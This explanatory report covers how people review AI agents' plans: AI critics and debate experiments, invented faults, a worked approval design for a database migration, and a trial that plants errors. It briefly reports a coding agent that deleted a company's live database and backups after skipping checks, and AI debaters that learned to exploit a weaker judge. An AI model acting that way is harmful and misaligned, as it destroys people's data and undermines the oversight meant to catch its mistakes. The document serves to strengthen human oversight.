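A critic can also attach a sentence or two to each suggestion. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to shortlist charity grants or films. An AI suggested criteria for ranking them. Half of the participants also saw a short critique of each criterion, such as a warning that ranking charities by past performance is unfair to new ones.

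Some participants said that the critiques made them reconsider their criteria or notice gaps in the data, but the measurements give little evidence of an effect. The two groups took almost the same number of actions (155 with critiques and 152 without). Shortlists varied more among people who saw critiques, but not significantly, and more variation is not necessarily better.

People who saw critiques agreed less with the statement that they had considered that the AI's suggestion could be wrong (3.1 against 4.1 out of five, p = 0.039), the opposite of the intended effect. This was one of the few significant differences, but the questionnaire had many items, so it may be due to chance. If the difference is real, people may have taken the critiques as a sign that somebody had already checked the suggestion. A reviewer might likewise see a minor comment on step 4 of a plan and assume that the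 critic had examined step 6 as well.

Participants also compared the critiques to cookie notices and other warnings they routinely ignore. One wanted to see rows of data that proved the critique's point, because "otherwise it's just noise." People with relevant expertise learned little from the critiques that was new to them.

### Debate and trained critics as aids to a judge

AI safety researchers have also studied critics as a way to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them.

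*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the early results on critique and debate. Experiments published in 2022 and 2024 found that critiques by language models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models also reported flaws that did not exist. Khan and colleagues (2024) found benefits from debate when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak benefits or none when the judge could see everything.

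In plan review, the failed backup is like the hidden text, because a critic with access to the log can show the reviewer the evidence. A missing row count is more like the other case, because the reviewer already has everything needed to notice it.

The most recent evidence with human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In a "consultancy", one copy argued for one of the statements, right or wrong, and the person could ask it questions.

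| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% (p = 0.028) |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% (p = 1.0) |
| Debate, with judges' answers combined by weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% (p = 0.028) |

Carro and colleagues see this as support for debate, and hearing both sides does seem better than hearing one. However, the people who read debates started from a lower score. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% afterwards could be chance. So could the gap between 57.6% and the 50% expected from guessing. The weighted vote is the strongest of the three results, but it needs several reviewers for each plan.

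Elasky and colleagues used AI judges, so their results may not apply to people, but their set-up is closer to plan review. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic, unlike a devil's advocate, could either agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of models, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with the critic and rejected right ones about as often as without the critic. The judge therefore got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which is the improvement a review step needs.

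In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. Those critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the solution much less once a critic had commented, treating the critic's opinion as something to rely on rather than verify. This pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit, so a designer could start with one critique and no replies.

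Vaccaro and colleagues found that an AI stronger than the human did better alone, on average, than the two did together. If a critic has to be better than the reviewer to be useful, the company might therefore ask why it needs the reviewer. Software can block the faults that a critic can prove. The reviewer is more useful for objections that depend on what the company wants, such as whether a month of storage is worth the cost, or on facts that no log records.

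### Critics built for agents' plans

Many systems that use a model to criticise an agent's plan send the criticism back to the agent instead of to a person. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), a separate "judge" model criticises the plan before the agent carries it out. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) has a model check its own plan. For each action, the model looks up what must be true beforehand, checks whether it is true and works out the state that follows. This routine would work well for the database plan if the rules required a complete backup before a deletion and the critic took the state of the backup from the log.

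A system for manufacturing decisions brings in a person. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes a critic with three options:

1. **Accept:** the recommendation passes a set of explicit checks and goes to the user with a record of how the system reached it.
2. **Revise:** the critic sends it back with instructions, up to a fixed number of times.
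3. **Escalate:** a person receives the recommendation, the checks it failed and the least additional information needed to settle the matter.

A person can overrule the critic, and the system records that they did. For step 6, the third option would give the reviewer the proposed deletion, the failed check ("complete backup exists") and a request for a test restore. That is much easier to act on than a general warning. But if a company let plans run without human review once the critic had accepted them, nobody would see the bad plans it missed.

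Chen and colleagues found with robot plans that even a correct diagnosis does not always lead to the right decision. A real critic will sometimes be wrong, so its users will probably make the right decision less often.

### Invented faults

When bad plans are rare, even a fairly good critic raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plans are bad, and that the critic objects to 80% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. It raises 114 objections, of which 16, or about one in seven, concern bad plans. A reviewer who finds that six out of seven objections are false alarms will soon ignore them, as people did with the critics in the group experiments. If the critic objected to only 1% of good plans, about 62% of its objections would concern bad ones.

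Developers can train critics on sound work as well as faulty work. *Personalization as Inverse Planning* (2026) describes a critic for presentation slides whose developers planted each type of fault in a slide with a probability of one half, so a critic that always or never objected could not score well. *CAST* (2026) reports that a critic for agents that use software tools found bad actions without triggering too many revisions. A critic trained with faults in half of its examples may still object too often when faults are rare, so the company should measure its false alarms on ordinary plans.

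Instructions can help too. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) limits its devil's advocate to 75 words and tells it not to make up facts about the candidates under discussion. A language model may break such a rule, so the interface should check whether each objection links to a real record and label those that don't as unverified. The critic also needs a way to report that it could not check something. Otherwise it must either invent a fault or give false reassurance about the backup.

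If the critic invents a fault, it does more damage when the agent defers to the critic and rewrites a good plan. In *CAST*, the best number of revision rounds depended on how the agent responded to criticism, so a limit that suits one agent may not suit another.

### Errors shared by planner and critic

A critic based on the agent's own model may accept the claim about the backup for the same reason that the agent made it. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems with several AI agents should use different models, because similar ones tend to agree too early and reinforce each other's mistakes. The paper is an opinion piece with no test on reviewers, but its reasoning is sound, if limited.

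Shared errors can also make a critic look better in testing than it is. Suppose 12 of the 20 bad plans come from false beliefs the critic shares, and it catches 90% of the other eight. It will catch about seven of the 20. If the company tests it only on faults staff have planted, such as missing steps, it may appear to catch 90%. The test set should therefore include mistakes the agent has actually made.

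A critic that sees only the plan has little basis for questioning the claim in step 6, even if it is a different model from the agent. Access to the log matters more here than which company built the critic. The critic should get the task and the records first, then list what a safe deletion requires before it reads the agent's reasons.

Agreement between the planning model and the critic should not reassure the reviewer much unless the critic can show what it checked. A message such as "Row counts: checked. Backup: not checked" is more useful on the screen than "No fault found", because it shows the reviewer where to look.

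### Persuasion

A model's criticism can persuade a reviewer even when it is wrong. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Those tasks differ from plan review, where the reviewer can often check the facts. But a critic that persuasive could talk people out of good plans as well as bad ones, and a reviewer who knows little about databases would have trouble resisting it.

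In debate experiments, Carro and colleagues found that when similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority with the right answer were more likely to give it up than those in the minority with the wrong answer were to correct it. The pattern reversed in more varied panels. They also cite research in which AI debaters trained to win over a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Developers should therefore reward a critic for being right about the plan rather than for changing the reviewer's mind.

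A fall in unsafe approvals does not show that a critic is safe. Suppose that two critics both cut the unsafe approval rate in the earlier example with 1,000 plans from 70% to 40%:

| | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Discrimination (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 95% | 70% | 1.12 |
| Critic A | 85% | 40% | 1.29 |
| Critic B | 75% | 40% | 0.93 |

A critic model can help reviewers tell good plans from bad ones, but it may instead mostly persuade them to reject plans, leaving them worse at telling the two apart than they would be without it. To find out which kind of critic it has, a company can show the critique on a random half of its test plans and compare the approval rates for good and bad plans with and without the critique.

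The interface can also leave less room for rhetoric by limiting the critic to a few short objections and showing the records that support the plan beside those that count against it. Reviewers should not have to argue with the critic in a chat. For example, if the backup file is the normal size and a test restore has succeeded, the screen should show both facts next to any warning that deleting the old database is dangerous.

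## A worked design and its trial: an agent that moves a database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, and all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the deletion took a single request to the company's cloud provider, and the agent later wrote that it had skipped basic checks and guessed which environment it was working in. A language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. But the case shows that backups don't protect a database if the agent can delete them too.

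The company in the database example should therefore begin by keeping its backups where the agent has no permission to delete them, which requires no reviewer. The screens below are for plans that still contain a step nobody can undo. All times, file sizes, approval rates and limits in the design and its trial are invented, except those with a named source.

### The screens

The administrator fills in the first screen while the agent is preparing its plan:

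> **Restrictions:** Do not change or delete any backup. Do not delete the last complete copy of the customer data.
>
> **Success means:** Every customer record is on the new server. We can restore all the data if the copy is damaged. No customer loses a change made during the move.

The next screen repeats the restrictions above the agent's six steps. Software, not the agent, fills in the two right-hand columns.

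| Step | Can we undo it? | Evidence (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create an empty database | Yes | None needed |
| 2. Make the old database read-only | Yes | None needed |
| 3. Copy all tables | Yes | Comes during the copy |
| 4. Compare row counts | Nothing to undo | Comes after step 3 |
| 5. Connect the application | Only until customers change records | Needs the result of step 4 |
| **6. Delete the old database** | **No** | Last backup 9 GB, previous ten 18–20 GB. Nobody has tested it. |

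Step 5 is easy to overlook. Once customers have changed records on the new server, going back to the old database would lose those changes.

This screen has no approve button. It leads to a short search for failures:

> It is a month from now. The move has failed and customer data is missing. What happened? Write one cause per line, including one that somebody could have discovered today. For each cause, choose a check, a change to the plan, or "accept the risk".

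After two minutes the administrator decides on steps 1 to 5 only. "Approve" and "Refuse" open the same box, where the administrator enters one sentence and a link to a record that supports it.

The agent carries out the five steps and stops. The last screen shows the row counts and the state of the backup, and asks about the deletion:

> Step 6 deletes the old database. Complete the sentence: "This is safe only if..." Which record shows that this is true?

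The choices are "Delete now" and "Keep for a month", and again both require a sentence and a link.

### What the screens cost and what they leave out

| Part of the review | Minutes (invented) | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions and success criteria | 1.5 | They give the reviewer a standard that doesn't come from the agent |
| Plan with evidence | 1.5 | Extra facts produced most of the improvement in Hossain and colleagues' permission experiment |
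| Failure search | 2 | It is the only question that can lead to a step missing from the list |
| Reason for the decision on steps 1–5 | 0.5 | It takes the same effort to approve as to refuse |
| Assumption prompt on step 6 | 1 | It sends the reviewer to the backup log just before a mistake becomes permanent |
| Reason for the decision on step 6 | 0.5 | It ties the decision to a record that a colleague can check |
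| **Total** | **7** | |

The column on whether a step can be undone follows Salerno and colleagues' recommendation that permission prompts show how far the user could recover.

The design leaves out several things on purpose. Reviewers don't draft their own plan, because that takes too long and many would include step 6 too. They answer an assumption prompt about only one step, because answering more questions did not reliably help people in Ghosh and colleagues' *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. There is no separate what-if prompt, because it would repeat the failure search. Reviewers can ask for a change but can't rewrite steps freely, because free editing made good plans worse in He and colleagues' study. No green ticks appear beside the success criteria, because people who missed an error while using Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display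 were more confident in their mistake. A model critic may be worth adding later, but it needs its own trial.

Seven minutes per plan is too long for routine work. Reviewing 1,000 plans this way would take 117 hours, while reviewing only the 50 that contain an irreversible step would take about six hours. People who are stopped too often find ways to avoid it. In 80 of the 290 reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues examined, the user had let the agent act without asking.

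### Planting errors in real plans

To find out whether the screens work, the company needs plans whose quality it already knows. It could take 60 real plans that went well and make a faulty version of each, with 15 errors of each type:

- **Incorrect step:** leave the plan's wording alone and change the record behind it, so that the backup log shows a failed backup.
- **Missing step:** delete the row count and renumber the rest.
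- **Irrelevant step:** add the removal of accounts that nobody has used for two years.
- **Wrong order:** copy the tables before making the old database read-only.

Each reviewer sees only one version of any plan. The two versions differ only in the planted error, so a difference in their approval rates cannot come from one plan being longer or harder than another.

Planted errors tend to be too easy. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) inserted 100 errors into psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and the models found them so readily that the test was useless. Making harder errors required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The company should first run its faulty plans through its own automatic checks and discard any errors they catch, because those would never reach a reviewer.

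Planted errors can also look artificial. Airports test their security staff by projecting stored X-ray images of weapons onto images of passengers' bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, and 34% looked wrong or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but 8% when it placed the weapon in a bag. Staff could learn to recognize the artificial images instead of learning to detect weapons. Before the trial, a few administrators who won't take part should see each planted error and judge whether an agent might have made it. Planting mistakes that the company's agents have actually made is better still.

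### Assigning reviewers and fixing the outcomes

Each reviewer is randomly assigned to the new screens or to a plain pair of buttons, "Approve" and "Reject". Both groups can open the same logs, and both stop twice, before step 1 and before the deletion, so that the trial doesn't also measure the benefit of a second stop. Over six weeks, each reviewer judges 24 plans, including six faulty ones in random positions. The company prepares the results of each step beforehand, and nothing the reviewer approves is run.

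Before anyone sees a plan, the company writes down two main outcomes, the unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate. A faulty plan counts as approved if the reviewer lets the faulty part go ahead. The trial succeeds only if the unsafe approval rate falls significantly and the 95% confidence interval for the change in the legitimate approval rate rules out a fall of more than eight percentage points. The company should also decide in advance how to treat people who drop out, since the least patient reviewers may quit when given the new screens.

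The eight-point limit is invented, and a company should work out what its own limit would mean. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plans are bad and the screens cut unsafe approvals by 15 points. Reviewers would stop three more bad plans. If refusals of good plans rose by the full eight points, reviewers would also refuse 78 more good plans, or 26 for each additional bad plan stopped. That is acceptable only if bad plans do serious harm.

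A quarter of the trial's plans are faulty, far more than in ordinary work. If only 2% were faulty, each reviewer would have to judge 300 plans to see six faulty ones, which would take 35 hours with the new screens. People are worse at spotting rare things, so both groups will probably catch a larger share of the errors in the trial than they would at work.

The trial tests the screens as a whole. A third group could see the evidence without answering any questions, which would show whether the questions add anything. But if unsafe approvals fell to 30% with the evidence alone and to 25% with the questions added, detecting the difference between those two rates would take about 416 reviewers in each group.

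### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose that reviewers with plain buttons approve 40% of the faulty plans, and that the company wants to detect a fall to 25%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of independent decisions in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

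Here p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that a trial of useless screens would produce a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the trial would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. The result is:

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

Six decisions by one reviewer are not independent. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than decisions by different people) to 1 (identical). The number of decisions has to grow by the design effect, in which m is the number of faulty plans per reviewer:

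Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC = 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2

The trial therefore needs about 298 decisions on faulty plans in each group. Each reviewer makes six such decisions, so each group needs 50 reviewers, or 100 in all.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions (all invented) | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| ICC of 0.1 | 38 |
| ICC of 0.4 | 75 |
| Twelve faulty plans per reviewer | 40 |
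| Unsafe approvals fall only to 30% | 118 |

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide. Those figures describe students in the same class, and decisions by the same person may well be more alike. A pilot with a few dozen reviewers would give a rough value for the correlation. The company should not use the pilot to set the expected benefit, because small studies give unreliable estimates and the published estimates tend to be too high. Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter. If a quarter of the reviewers might leave, the company should recruit 67 per group.

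With 18 sound plans per reviewer and the same ICC, the trial would estimate the change in legitimate approvals to within four or five percentage points. Its estimates for each type of error would be imprecise, since each group would make only about 75 decisions on each type.

Recruiting more reviewers cannot make up for having too few plans. A hundred reviewers who all judged the same six faulty plans would show only how well the screens work on those six. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that adding participants makes false positives more likely if the analysis ignores differences between plans. The analysis should therefore be a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between reviewers and between plans. Even then, the number of plans limits the trial's power however many people take part, as *Power contours*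 (2019) explains. With 60 faulty plans, about five reviewers in each group see each one.

The formula above doesn't account for the screens helping more with some plans than with others, but a simulation can. For *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), researchers fitted a mixed model to data from 57 pilot participants, replaced the pilot's effects with the effects they wanted to detect, and generated artificial results for studies of 100 to 500 people. The simulated studies of 300 people had more than 80% power.

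### Why the effect may fade

A question that makes reviewers think at first may get a stock answer within days. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a single session went on, and a similar decline may occur over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents in public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code by human programmers did not rise over the same months.

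Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during the study, and better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments. Planted errors avoid this problem, because the company knows how many faults there were to find.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate these changes. The paper is about tools that recommend a decision, but the definitions also fit review screens. Suppose that in week six, reviewers approve 40% of faulty plans if they have never had the screens, 35% if they have had them from the start, 25% if they get them for the first time that week, and 45% if they have just lost them.

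| Effect | Comparison in week six | Change in unsafe approvals (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had the screens, against never | 5 points lower |
| Immediate | First use, against never | 15 points lower |
| Habituation | Always had them, against first use | 10 points higher |
| Skilling | Just lost them, against never | 5 points higher |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation (−15 + 10 = −5). In this example the screens still work on newcomers but have lost most of their effect on regular users, so the company should vary the questions or use them less often. If the immediate effect had also shrunk, the cause would be something else, perhaps a change in the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. The skilling effect suggests that reviewers have come to depend on the screens. Habituation can also be helpful, if people need a few weeks to learn a new display.

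To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose that some reviewers always have the tool, some never have it, some start at different times and some stop at different times. A six-week trial would need 12 schedules. With 100 reviewers split evenly, each schedule would have about eight people, which is too few to measure the effects. Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering two fixed groups when reviewers are scarce.

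A cheaper compromise is to run the two groups for six weeks, then split each in half for two more weeks and another 24 plans. Half of the plain-button group gets the screens, and half of the other group loses them. With 25 reviewers in each of the four resulting groups, the company could estimate each effect only to within about 15 points either way, so it would detect a collapse but not a gradual decline.

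Randomising the screens plan by plan would be easier, but it gives misleading results when reviewers' habits carry over from one plan to the next. A reviewer who gets the new screens for half of the plans has only half as much practice with them, and half as much time to get bored of them, as someone who always gets them. Only 51 of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over time. If colleagues are likely to share answers, the trial should randomise whole offices instead of individuals, which requires more reviewers.

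### Watching the screens in daily use

The company should keep planting errors after the trial. Airports run a similar test by projecting images of prohibited items into the X-rays of 1–4% of bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at one airport. Screeners who did better on them also did better when people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. A test score one standard deviation higher went with roughly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. Screeners found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so reviewers' scores on planted errors probably overstate the share of real errors they catch.

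Software could replace about 3% of the plans awaiting review with faulty versions and block the agent from acting on them, whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers should know that this happens and learn immediately whether they caught the fault. They should then review the genuine plan from scratch, since it may have a fault of its own. The airport's data included hits and misses but no usable false alarm rate, so the company should also plant plans it knows are sound.

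Planted errors can show how well a team reviews plans much sooner than they can show how well one person does. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Decisions that affect someone's job need a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9, and reaching 0.9 took 481 tests on average. A reviewer who sees 20 plans a week, 3% of them with planted errors, would need more than three years to reach 100 tests. Managers should therefore not discipline anyone over a few missed errors.

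The limits in the next table are invented starting points.

| Sign of failure | What to check first | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A third of a reviewer's reasons repeat earlier ones or the plan's own words | Whether the question fits these plans | Reword it or ask it less often, and have a colleague read a sample of the linked records |
| Median time on the screens falls by half | Whether the reviewer still opens the records and catches planted errors | If not, rotate reviewers and send the next few irreversible steps to a second person |
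| The team approves more than 30% of planted errors over three months | Which type of error passes | Have software block that type if it can, otherwise change the evidence or the question |
| The team approves as many planted errors as the plain-button group did in the trial | Whether the planted errors have become harder | Withdraw the screens and require two separate approvals until a new design passes a trial |
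| Reviewers refuse more than 10% of planted sound plans | Whether the failure search produces far-fetched causes | Shorten it, and tell reviewers how often plans really fail |
| Reviewers catch nearly all planted errors | Whether they recognise the test | Replace the easiest errors |

Review time should mean the time a reviewer is active on the screens. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between the submission of code and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. The time probably rose because the code was waiting in a queue. A shorter active time may also be a sign of skill, so the response to it depends on whether reviewers catch the planted errors.

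*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds the rates at which reviewers edit and reject proposals to what should be watched. If approval has become a formality, the agent is in practice more independent than the company's policy states. Yu and colleagues also suggest auditing long runs of approvals, but if 2% of plans are bad, 36% of runs of 50 plans will contain no bad ones, and a careful reviewer would be right to approve all 50.
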